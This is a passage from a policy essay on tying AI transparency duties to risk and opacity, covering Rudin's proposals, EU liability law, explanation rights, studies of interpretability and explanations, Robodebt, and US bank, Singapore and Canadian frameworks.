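COMPAS is an odd example to use for a ban on complex models, however, because Rudin thinks it is probably not complex. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. That makes the problem secrecy, which a disclosure duty would solve without a ban. Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid is better evidence about complexity. The algorithms her team tried for predicting failures differed in accuracy by at most 1%, while interpreting the results let the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions.

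How strict the first proposal is depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the 2018 version, a company would be in breach if an equally accurate interpretable model existed, so a rival or a regulator could prove the breach by building one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, restates the proposal so that the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and says that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions. That is probably true, partly because a company can't prove that no such model exists, only that it looked for one and didn't find it. Rudin also concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from work that would benefit society, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models that they release to the public.

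The second proposal is more practical because it requires one extra experiment and lets the buyer decide whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of understanding. For the sepsis alert, a fair test would compare the model with the best interpretable model anyone could train on the same data. Duke's model beat a standard early-warning score, which shows only that it is better than a simple checklist.

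### The reply that testing matters more

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never worked by Rudin's standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved it wrong. On this view, a regulator should ask whether a tool works, and requiring a less accurate model because people can follow it will lead to more deaths.

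In a 2021 *Science* article, Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a similar argument against requiring post-hoc explanations of medical AI. Such explanations can change sharply after a tiny change in the input, and they give doctors a false sense of understanding the model. Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely more on clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices.

Babic and colleagues disagree with Rudin less than the titles of their articles suggest. Both think post-hoc explanations are unreliable, and Rudin adds that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Both accept that simple models often do as well as complex ones on structured data. Babic and colleagues even prefer an interpretable model for allocating something scarce, such as dialysis machines, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because people are owed a fair procedure as well as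 a good result. The hiring tool arguably qualifies, since it allocates interviews. The two sides disagree mainly about images, genetic sequences and similar data, where complex models have had a clear advantage and Rudin is more hopeful that interpretable ones can match them.

A well-known case shows the limits of testing accuracy. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Those patients did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A test on more of the same records would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have put people with asthma in danger. The researchers noticed the pattern because they had also trained models they could read. A trial in actual use could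 also have caught the problem, though patients might have been harmed first.

The argument for testing also assumes that the devices are tested. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that most AI devices had reached the US market without a clinical trial, and the FDA's public summaries suggest that this remained common. Until that changes, buyers often can't see the evidence behind the claim that a device works and so needn't be understood. Rudin's second proposal would fit well with a trial requirement, since both rely on measurement rather than arguments about opacity.

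### When complexity helps the injured person

European liability law treats opacity as a problem of proof. Someone injured by a product normally has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product, and Article 10(4) lets a court presume the defect, the causal link or both when the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed evidence. The claimant must still show that the defect or the link is likely.

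Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis alert that fails to go off while a patient deteriorates, and the patient loses a foot. The patient's lawyers can show that the vital signs were alarming and that similar patients triggered the alert, but not what went wrong in the model's weights. According to the directive's recitals, they don't have to explain how the system works or how its workings make their case harder to prove. If the court applies the presumption, the company has to rebut it. If the alert had been a points table, the lawyers could have added up the points themselves and would not have needed the presumption.

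Article 10(4) does not require anyone to write a document, but it makes opacity expensive because a company that cannot account for its product's behaviour is more likely to lose in court. Companies therefore have a reason to keep good logs and test results. The court assesses the difficulty a particular claimant faces after the harm has occurred, so a company gains little by calling its model simple in its marketing.

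The article applies only to the harms the directive covers, which are death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. These do not include discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help a rejected job applicant. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion directive to ease the burden of proof in claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the product directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date. Courts will need some years to settle how much difficulty counts as "excessive".

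### Explanation duties with no discount for opacity

Other laws require the same explanation whatever the model. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the bureau had reached that conclusion. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection law entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

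A company can't avoid this duty by pointing to the complexity of its model or by simply claiming a trade secret. If it claims a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. A bureau can do this for a neural network by changing an input and running the model again. The answer is at least true of the model, unlike an approximation from a second model. Rudin objects that such statements rarely suffice for high-stakes decisions, because the smallest change that would reverse the result differs from person to person. Being told that you needed $1,000 less debt doesn't help much if the problem is that the lender has the wrong income on file.

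US lenders have had a similar duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually used. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this duty applies fully to complex algorithms, so a lender may not use a model if it cannot identify the specific reasons for refusing credit. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as its leadership changed direction, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, not from guidance.

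These duties are harder to meet with opaque models, even though no one has to measure opacity. A lender that uses a points table can read the reasons off the table, while one that uses a neural network has to find a method of producing accurate reasons and bears the legal risk if the method is wrong.

### What an opacity scale would have asked of Robodebt

Robodebt, which produced 794,000 false debts, is the obvious test for any rule that sets lighter duties for simple systems. We can ask what would have happened if Australia had applied rules like these to welfare decisions in 2016.

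| Rule or proposal | What it would have asked of Robodebt |
| --- | --- |
| Users must be able to check the basis, as in the FDA's fourth criterion | An account of the averaging that recipients could follow |
| More information for models that learn from data | Nothing extra |
| Rudin's ban or reporting duty | Nothing, because the formula was already interpretable |
| Easier proof for complex products | Nothing, because the arithmetic was simple |
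| Reasons for every decision, as in *Dun & Bradstreet* | An account of the averaging in each case |

The rules that would have helped with Robodebt depend on what the affected person knows. A scale based on intrinsic opacity would have put the system in its lightest tier even if the agency had reported its opacity accurately.

A defender of the opacity scale can reply that Robodebt's harm came from secrecy and lack of review, and that no one proposes to excuse a government from telling people how it calculated their debts. The history supports much of this. Outsiders soon found the fault even though the letters did not explain the calculation, and from March 2017 members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Carney, then a tribunal member, made some of the first such rulings. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level,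 and the department did not appeal to the higher level, where decisions were published, so it could keep sending letters to other people despite repeated losses.

The reply explains what went wrong, but it implies that technical opacity was the wrong basis for scaling transparency duties. Publishing the formula would have taken one sentence, and a rule could reasonably require that of every system, simple or complex. An independent legal review before launch would have taken far more work. The case for requiring one depended on how many people would receive the letters and how little money many of them had, and it would have been the same if a neural network had calculated the debts.

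## Measuring opacity, and how such a measure would be gamed

A rule that scales duties with opacity needs a way to measure opacity, but researchers have no agreed unit for it. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not score how interpretable each one was, because they saw no consistent and objective way to compare different kinds of model. They used proxies instead, such as the size of a decision tree. Legislators may also have to use proxies, but they should know what each one misses, because companies will design their products around whatever the law measures.

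### Counting what is in the model

The easiest measure of opacity to apply is the type of model. A law could class neural networks as opaque, and points tables and decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions) as clear. This would classify both versions of the hiring tool correctly, but it would also class a decision tree with 10,000 branches as clear, even though a person would struggle to follow it.

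In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well a model's type predicts people's understanding of it. They asked 1,000 people recruited online to work out the yes-or-no outputs of three small models by hand, then to say what each model would output if one input changed. Guessing would have scored 50%. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

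| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work out the output | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Work out the output after a change | 77% | 62% | 54% |

Most experts would expect this order. But logistic regression, which they usually call interpretable, came out closer to the neural network than to the tree, and the network had only three units in its hidden layer.

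Counting rules, parameters or calculation steps would classify the giant flow chart as opaque. Slack and colleagues found that people took longer as the number of steps rose, but accuracy showed a clear drop only for decision trees. People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which suggests a limit of around 100 steps, but the study included no other models that large. A legal threshold near 100 would be easy to enforce but of little use, because the film recommender, the sepsis alert and most other machine learning systems would be far above it.

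Length may also affect speed more than understanding. In the experiments in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer rules and unfamiliar concepts slowed readers down but had much less effect on whether they answered correctly. The delay matters far more to a doctor with two minutes than to a tribunal with two weeks.

A count also depends on where the counting starts. If a three-line points table includes the line "add the employability index", and a neural network produces that index, counting only the table's lines leaves out nearly all the complexity.

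### Testing people instead

A more direct measure is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied it in four experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but the experiments varied whether it used two inputs or eight and whether people could see its formula. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output, while those who saw the eight-input formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

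The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Information overload seems to be the reason, because the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out which apartments were unusual.

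A model can therefore do well on simulatability without helping anyone catch its mistakes. A law might instead measure how well people catch those mistakes, which is closer to the purpose of a safety rule. In a trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of an X-ray the model had used.

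The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. A deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not help clinicians recover, even when the heatmaps highlighted bone density instead of the lungs.

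Heatmaps explain little, and they have not done much better elsewhere. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Language models can now produce written explanations of their answers, so the older results might no longer hold. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

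Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how well people catch errors in AI answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and maths problems too hard for them, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Their published rates imply the following:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
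| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. This seems to undervalue the reasoning a little, since it led people to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, though it didn't help them catch mistakes. Only the two-sided version seems to have done that, and a drop of six points is weak evidence with 25 people in each group.

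The best recent result in favor of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues say the explanations helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their own breakdown contains no evidence for this.

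When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time when they saw a step-by-step explanation and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. The step-by-step version was also right slightly more often. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that all versions got right or all got wrong, the explanations had no significant effect, but this also removed cases where AI advice could have made the most difference.

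The results also vary by task and by reader. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), language-model explanations gave the best accuracy and recovery from errors on law-school admission problems, but a different kind of help worked best for visual puzzles. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

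A score from such a test therefore depends on the model, the screen, the task and the readers. A law could still use such a score, but it would have to specify the readers and require a new test when the screen changes. It should also keep the provider from choosing the questions. In Hong and Roth's study, people given no explanation correctly predicted 82% of the answers to one type of follow-up question and 36% of the answers to another. A provider that chose the easy type could therefore get a good score without explaining anything.

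Using language models in place of human testers would be cheaper. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanation, and then the test no longer measures whether the explanation works. On questions with two possible answers, Hong and Roth's automated judge matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

### What the opacity buys

Another possible measure is the accuracy gap, the accuracy a provider would lose by switching to the best interpretable model. Rudin's reporting proposal relies on it. The gap shows whether an opaque model is more accurate, not how opaque it is. A neural network with no gap is still just as hard to understand.

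For data in tables, the performance gap between interpretable and black-box models is often tiny. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate readable curve for each input, scored 0.8430 at detecting heart disease, and the best black box scored 0.8440. The gap was wider in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where a black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results don't cover images or free text, where complex models have had a clearer advantage.

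A provider can inflate the gap, even unintentionally, by comparing its product with a weak interpretable model. Billa and colleagues found that no interpretable method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories, so a provider that tries only one may miss a much better one. A rule could require comparisons with several named methods, or let outsiders submit their own models.

### How a provider could look simpler than it is

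With so few opacity-based rules in force, the tactics below are mostly predictions, although some have observed behaviour behind them.

One way to game a measure of opacity is to split a model into simple parts. The German firm could replace its neural network with 40 small points tables that each vote on an applicant, and submit a page of documentation for each. Every table would pass a test based on model type or size. But Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved that a combination can be far harder to explain than its parts. Even with two linear models voting, for example, finding the smallest set of facts that settles the outcome is computationally hard. Combinations of a few decision trees remain manageable.

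These are worst-case results for large numbers of inputs. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a computer could check all 1,024 combinations. Still, a regulator can't assume that a system is clear just because each part is. No one has documented a company splitting a model for this reason. The remedy would be to judge connected modules as one system, as in the Commission's draft guidelines on influence.

A provider could instead keep the neural network, attach a post-hoc explanation and call the system understandable. Such explanations can misrepresent the model, but some supervisors still give them weight. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises guidance from international insurance supervisors under which insurers could allow complex AI only where they have tools to explain it. The guidance acknowledges the tools' limits and suggests considering simpler models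 where the risks are high. There is no evidence yet that insurers use attached explanations to understate opacity.

A rule that accepts attached explanations should state how much error it tolerates. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that regulators cannot demand whatever combination of simplicity and accuracy they want, because for some models no explanation achieves it. A rule that just requires "full explainability" would leave providers to decide what that means.

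Providers could also claim that their own experts understand the system. This may be true without helping the hospital, because opacity depends on the reader. Surveys suggest that companies claim fairly modest understanding when their answers have no consequences. A Bank of England witness told a UK Parliament committee that only 34% of management felt they fully grasped the complexities of the models their firms were using. The Bank has since published another survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on its results, 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from others, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances.

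About 100 firms reported on themselves in that survey. If answering "yes" had put them in a lighter tier, more of them would probably have claimed a deep understanding. This is a good reason not to base a tier on the provider's own opinion.

### The effect on model choice

A company can also respond to an opacity scale, without making any false statement, by choosing a simpler, less accurate model to reduce paperwork. Whether it does so probably depends on who bears the losses from the model's errors. Suppose a lender's complex model prevents 20 more defaults a year than a simple one, each costing €3,000. The lender won't give up €60,000 a year to avoid the roughly €8,000 that Renda and colleagues estimated for documents and information. But the hiring firm loses nothing directly when its software ranks a good applicant 200th, so it might choose the simpler model.

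Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, simulated what lenders and borrowers could lose, using a model trained on the credit records of over 200,000 borrowers, with more than 500 variables. Without restrictions, a lender using the model would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Forcing the lender to use a simple formula narrowed this difference by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. Allowing a complex model, but checking it with an explanation designed to detect group differences, brought the difference close to zero and kept the predictions good.

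This argument strongly supports aiming explanations at a particular harm. It counts less strongly against interpretable models, because the simple formula was a linear regression on a few variables, and newer interpretable methods do much better. It also shows only how a rule could affect lenders and provides no evidence of how any lender has behaved.

Where the accuracy gap is small, pushing companies towards simpler models is a benefit. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small take significantly longer to train, and a lighter tier would help offset that extra work. Researchers are already producing candidate models. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matches black-box models on some datasets and trails them on others. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports versions of a large pre-trained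 model that come within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque one, averaged over 55 datasets.

Interpretable models can also run faster. In the heart-disease study, the explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one black-box model took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. But an opacity charge rewards developers for lowering whatever the law measures. If the law counts rules, engineers will write shorter lists of rules, whether or not anyone understands them better.

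### Checking a claim of low opacity against a claim of low influence

An outsider can easily check some claims of low opacity. If the German firm says its product is a 12-line points table, a researcher can check this with the table and a sample of past applications with their scores. If the table reproduces the scores, the claim is true for every customer until the software changes.

A claim that users understand the system is harder to check because the researcher has to test users. Members of the public are cheap to recruit. Palod and colleagues paid 125 participants at most $5 each, for a maximum of $625. Doctors and judges cost more to recruit and have less time.

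Claims of low influence always require evidence about users, which an experiment can provide. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for patients on a computer, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and adding simple explanations did not increase that influence. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions, so asking users is a poor substitute for observing them.

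Another way is to look at records. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers an AI tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, where physicians reviewed 1,469 records. An average can hide the tool's influence in the cases that matter most. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, which suggests modest influence, but of the 115 cases in which the tool made a harmful recommendation, 67 had that recommendation in the final notes. The reviewers needed access to patient records, and their result, from three months in 2024, could be quite different at a busier hospital.

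Low opacity is therefore the easier claim to check when it concerns the software itself, but only slightly easier when it concerns what people understand. A rule could allow the claim about the software once an outsider has compared the published model with the product's outputs. For the claim about understanding, it could require a test with typical users, run by someone other than the provider.

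## Combining risk and opacity in one rule: banks, Singapore and Canada

A rule can scale required transparency with both risk and opacity. Bank supervisors have used both for years, because a bank can lose money on a model either when a great deal depends on it or when nobody at the bank understands it. The documentation mostly goes to the bank's own reviewers and to government examiners. Canada and Singapore also use both factors, but each combines them differently, and the method determines which systems face heavy requirements.

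### US banks: materiality first, then complexity

In April 2026 the three main US federal bank regulators replaced 2011 guidance on models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers models such as those that price loans or estimate losses.

Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality (how much it matters) depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how important the model's output is to the bank's business decisions. The bank can often measure this, for example by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose takes more judgment to assess. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks is generally more material than one that does neither.

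A model also has inherent risk, which comes from how it is built. This risk rises with the model's complexity and the number and importance of its assumptions, and it also depends on the quality of the inputs and any gaps in the data. Overall model risk depends on both inherent risk and materiality, but the regulators give no formula for combining them.

Suppose a bank prices $20 billion of mortgages with a ten-input regression and uses a neural network to forecast how many people will phone its helpline. The regression has high materiality and fairly low inherent risk, while the network has low materiality and fairly high inherent risk. The bank may deem the network immaterial, in which case it has to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The regression needs rigorous oversight even though it is simple. If the bank later replaced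 the regression with a neural network, it would be expected to test the new model even more rigorously, because testing should match both complexity and materiality.

Complexity therefore matters a lot for important models but very little for the rest. This is sensible for something like the film recommender. But materiality here means importance to the bank, and model risk means possible "adverse financial consequences". A model that wrongly refuses a thousand people small loans may cost the bank almost nothing. Someone adapting the method to hiring or welfare would have to measure exposure by the people affected rather than the owner's money at stake, because a harmful system can look like a source of revenue to its owner, as Robodebt's formula did to the government that ran it.

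SR 26-2 also allows different kinds of evidence for different models. Reviewers normally check whether a model's design makes theoretical sense, but the Federal Reserve suggests that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or to compare the model with others. Similarly, a vendor may withhold its model's code or data, but the bank should still learn what it can about the design and keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

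### What changed from the 2011 guidance

The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, already linked model risk to complexity, uncertain inputs, breadth of use and potential impact. SR 26-2 organises these factors more clearly and is less demanding. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, and for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it failed. SR 26-2 doesn't call for an annual review, and its short passage on documentation mainly describes how good records help the bank, such as by keeping operations going and tracking problems.

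The definition of a model is narrower too. In 2011 it covered quantitative methods that met certain conditions, and now the method must also be "complex". SR 26-2 expressly excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank that used Robodebt's formula could therefore treat it as outside the guidance, however many customers it affected.

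The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore omits the systems that are easiest to understand and many of those that are hardest. Banks are still supposed to apply their general risk management to whatever the guidance doesn't cover. That may be enough for a spreadsheet, but an opinion piece in American Banker objects that agents often work in networks, where one agent's error becomes the next one's input, and that SR 26-2 does not address who is responsible for the consequences.

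The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does unusual business for its size.

None of this is binding. SR 26-2 states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of models. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice from one of the three regulators, says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Under either wording, an examiner who finds that a model is poorly documented must link this to an unsafe practice or a breach of law before objecting. Missing paperwork is rarely unsafe by itself, so the change weakens SR 26-2 more as a transparency rule than as a rule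 for preventing losses.

The OCC's framework for national bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), partly fills the gap on agents. It was issued on 4 November and takes its title from the US administration's new name for AI. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given them and how closely people oversee the result, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

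Opacity still has a small place in the framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists nine factors that a bank could consider, including explainability and whether a decision can be reversed. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable standards.

### Singapore's three factors

In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines that give opacity and risk more equal weight. Banks, insurers and other financial firms would rate each use of AI on at least impact, complexity and reliance, according to Baker McKenzie. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes impact as the potential consequence of the AI's failure or misuse, so it is close to stakes. Reliance is close to influence.

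Firms would make the assessment twice, once as if there were no controls and once with the controls in place. Comparing the two ratings shows how much the firm depends on its controls. If a bank rates a credit model "high" before controls and "low" after them, an examiner knows to ask about the controls. An examiner who saw only the second rating might not review the model at all.

Bird & Bird's *Singapore* reports that the regulator includes complexity because newer and more complex AI brings greater risks that people understand less well. One specific worry is that firms won't be able to explain their decisions about customers. Opacity makes risk estimates less reliable, and rating complexity separately is a way to allow for that.

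The draft's method for rating systems causes a problem when the draft also uses it to set how much explainability a firm should require. That amount depends on the system's assessed materiality, which rises with complexity, so a firm could have to demand more explanation of a model partly because the model is hard to explain. This is useful where the bank can choose a simpler model or press a vendor for details. Where the opacity is intrinsic to the model, requiring testing would do more good.

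One provision does move in that direction, calling for "compensatory testing to address informational gaps" where outside vendors disclose too little, as the industry's response quotes the draft. The draft also excludes tools whose outputs rest only on predefined rules, so Singapore would not apply the guidelines to Robodebt's formula either, and the formula's high impact would never be rated.

### The objection to complexity

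The main objection came from the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body with about 150 member firms. ASIFMA (2026) told MAS that most of its members did not want complexity as a primary factor. It argued that complexity is not a reliable guide to harm, because a simple model can greatly affect clients while a complex one used only by staff may do little damage. It also said that complexity is a poor long-term measure because the technology keeps changing, and that the factor is less useful because the draft treats every AI agent as complex. ASIFMA would allow technical characteristics only to adjust a rating based on impact and reliance.

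The welfare formula and the film recommender both fit the first argument, but that argument only counts against using complexity alone, which MAS did not propose. A simple model that could ruin clients would still score high on impact. The model's overall rating would depend on how a firm combines the three ratings, and a firm that averaged them could let low complexity dilute high impact.

The argument about changing technology is stronger. If the rating depends on the technique, and most banks soon use agents, nearly every system will be rated "complex" and the factor will no longer distinguish between them. It would be better to ask the firm whether its staff can explain why the system produced a given output, and how they know. The answer can change as tools improve, without anyone rewriting the guidelines. ASIFMA's members would save work if the complexity factor were dropped, but this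 argument doesn't depend on their motives.

ASIFMA also claimed that regulators around the world were giving complexity less emphasis, but it didn't name any. Less than three months later, SR 26-2 kept complexity as part of inherent risk. The OCC's framework for agents is closer to what ASIFMA described, so the American evidence is mixed.

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that firms can phase them in. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives October 2027 as the start for oversight and risk management systems and October 2028 for controls over each system's life cycle. The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition. ASIFMA had asked for a longer or phased one, and MAS met its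 request on this point.

The evidence is less clear on whether it also won the argument about complexity. The four key expectations listed in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) include applying the guidelines in proportion to risk, but they don't mention the three factors. The guidelines may have kept complexity as a factor, given it less weight or dropped it.

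### Canada's points

Canada's federal government turns the same kind of judgment into a score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires departments to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. The directive explicitly covers rule-based systems, so a system like Robodebt would have needed an assessment in Canada.

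Most questions add points for risk, based on factors such as whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, how long a decision's effects last, whether those effects can be reversed and what personal data the system uses. Two questions add points for opacity, one if the algorithm is a trade secret and the other if its process is difficult to interpret or explain. Each adds only a few points to a scale that runs well past a hundred, so opacity can move a borderline system into a higher level but can't put a harmless one near the top. Opacity therefore has roughly the secondary role that ASIFMA wanted for complexity.

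Separating secrecy from difficulty is a good idea because the remedies differ. A department can remove the points for secrecy by publishing the algorithm or buying a product whose vendor allows publication, but it can remove the points for difficulty only by using a different model. The directive also deals with secrecy directly by telling departments to secure the right to examine and test proprietary software they buy.

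Another set of questions awards points for mitigation, such as consulting outside experts, testing data for bias and giving people a way to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, its risk score falls by 15%. The resulting score, as a share of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies. The main requirements at each level are as follows.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Explanation for the person affected | Final decision |
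| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | None | A general account of common results | System may decide |
| II | 26–50% | At least one source of expertise | On request after a refusal | System may decide |
| III | 51–75% | At least one source of expertise | With every refusal | A human must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two sources, or a published specification | With every refusal | A human must decide |

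The deduction matters most near the boundaries between levels. Suppose a department's benefits system scores 57% (level III). Enough mitigation points lower the score to about 48% (level II). The department may then let the system refuse people without a human making the final decision, and it has to explain a refusal only to those who ask.

This seems like a bad trade. The department has rightly consulted experts and tested its data, but it may now drop two protections that serve a different purpose, even though a refusal affects the applicant as much as before. Because the discount is all or nothing, a department with 79% of the mitigation points also has a strong reason to look for one more box to tick. Singapore's approach of keeping the ratings before and after controls side by side would be safer if the rating before controls still determined the duties owed to the affected person.

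Departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems, and most of the assessments they have published came out at level I or II. Departments may be underscoring their systems, but they may also be automating their easy cases first, or designing systems to stay out of level III by leaving refusals to staff.

Canada's immigration department, for example, rated its tool for sorting visitor visa applications level II. That rating is defensible because the tool only picks out routine applications for quick approval on eligibility, and officers handle the rest, including every refusal. A critic could reply that applicants the tool passes over wait longer and get a more sceptical reading, and that describing the tool as one that only approves people can make this easy to miss. Independent assessors could settle the question by rescoring a sample of systems. They could start from the published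 answers, which they could not do with the EU's shortened register entries.

### Scoring the four systems

Suppose a regulator rates each system's risk and opacity from 1 to 4. The welfare-debt formula scores 4 for risk and 1 for opacity, the film recommender 1 and 4, the sepsis alert 4 and 4, and the staff-rota spreadsheet 1 and 1. The regulator could combine the two scores by adding them, multiplying them or taking the higher one.

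The debt formula and the recommender both score 5 by addition, 4 by multiplication and 4 by taking the maximum, so they rank equally under all three methods. This is because swapping a system's risk and opacity scores doesn't change the result. A legislator who thinks false debts are worse than bad film recommendations has to treat risk and opacity differently.

One option is to weight the two factors. If risk counts double, the debt formula scores 9 and the recommender 6. But there is no natural value for the weight, and industry groups would lobby over it at every revision. Another option, closer to SR 26-2, is for risk to set the tier and opacity to raise it by one step, unless the risk is minimal.

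Suppose a company that sells a sepsis alert understates the alert's risk as 2. It might say that the alert only supports routine monitoring and that a nurse always checks the patient. The last column shows the resulting score.

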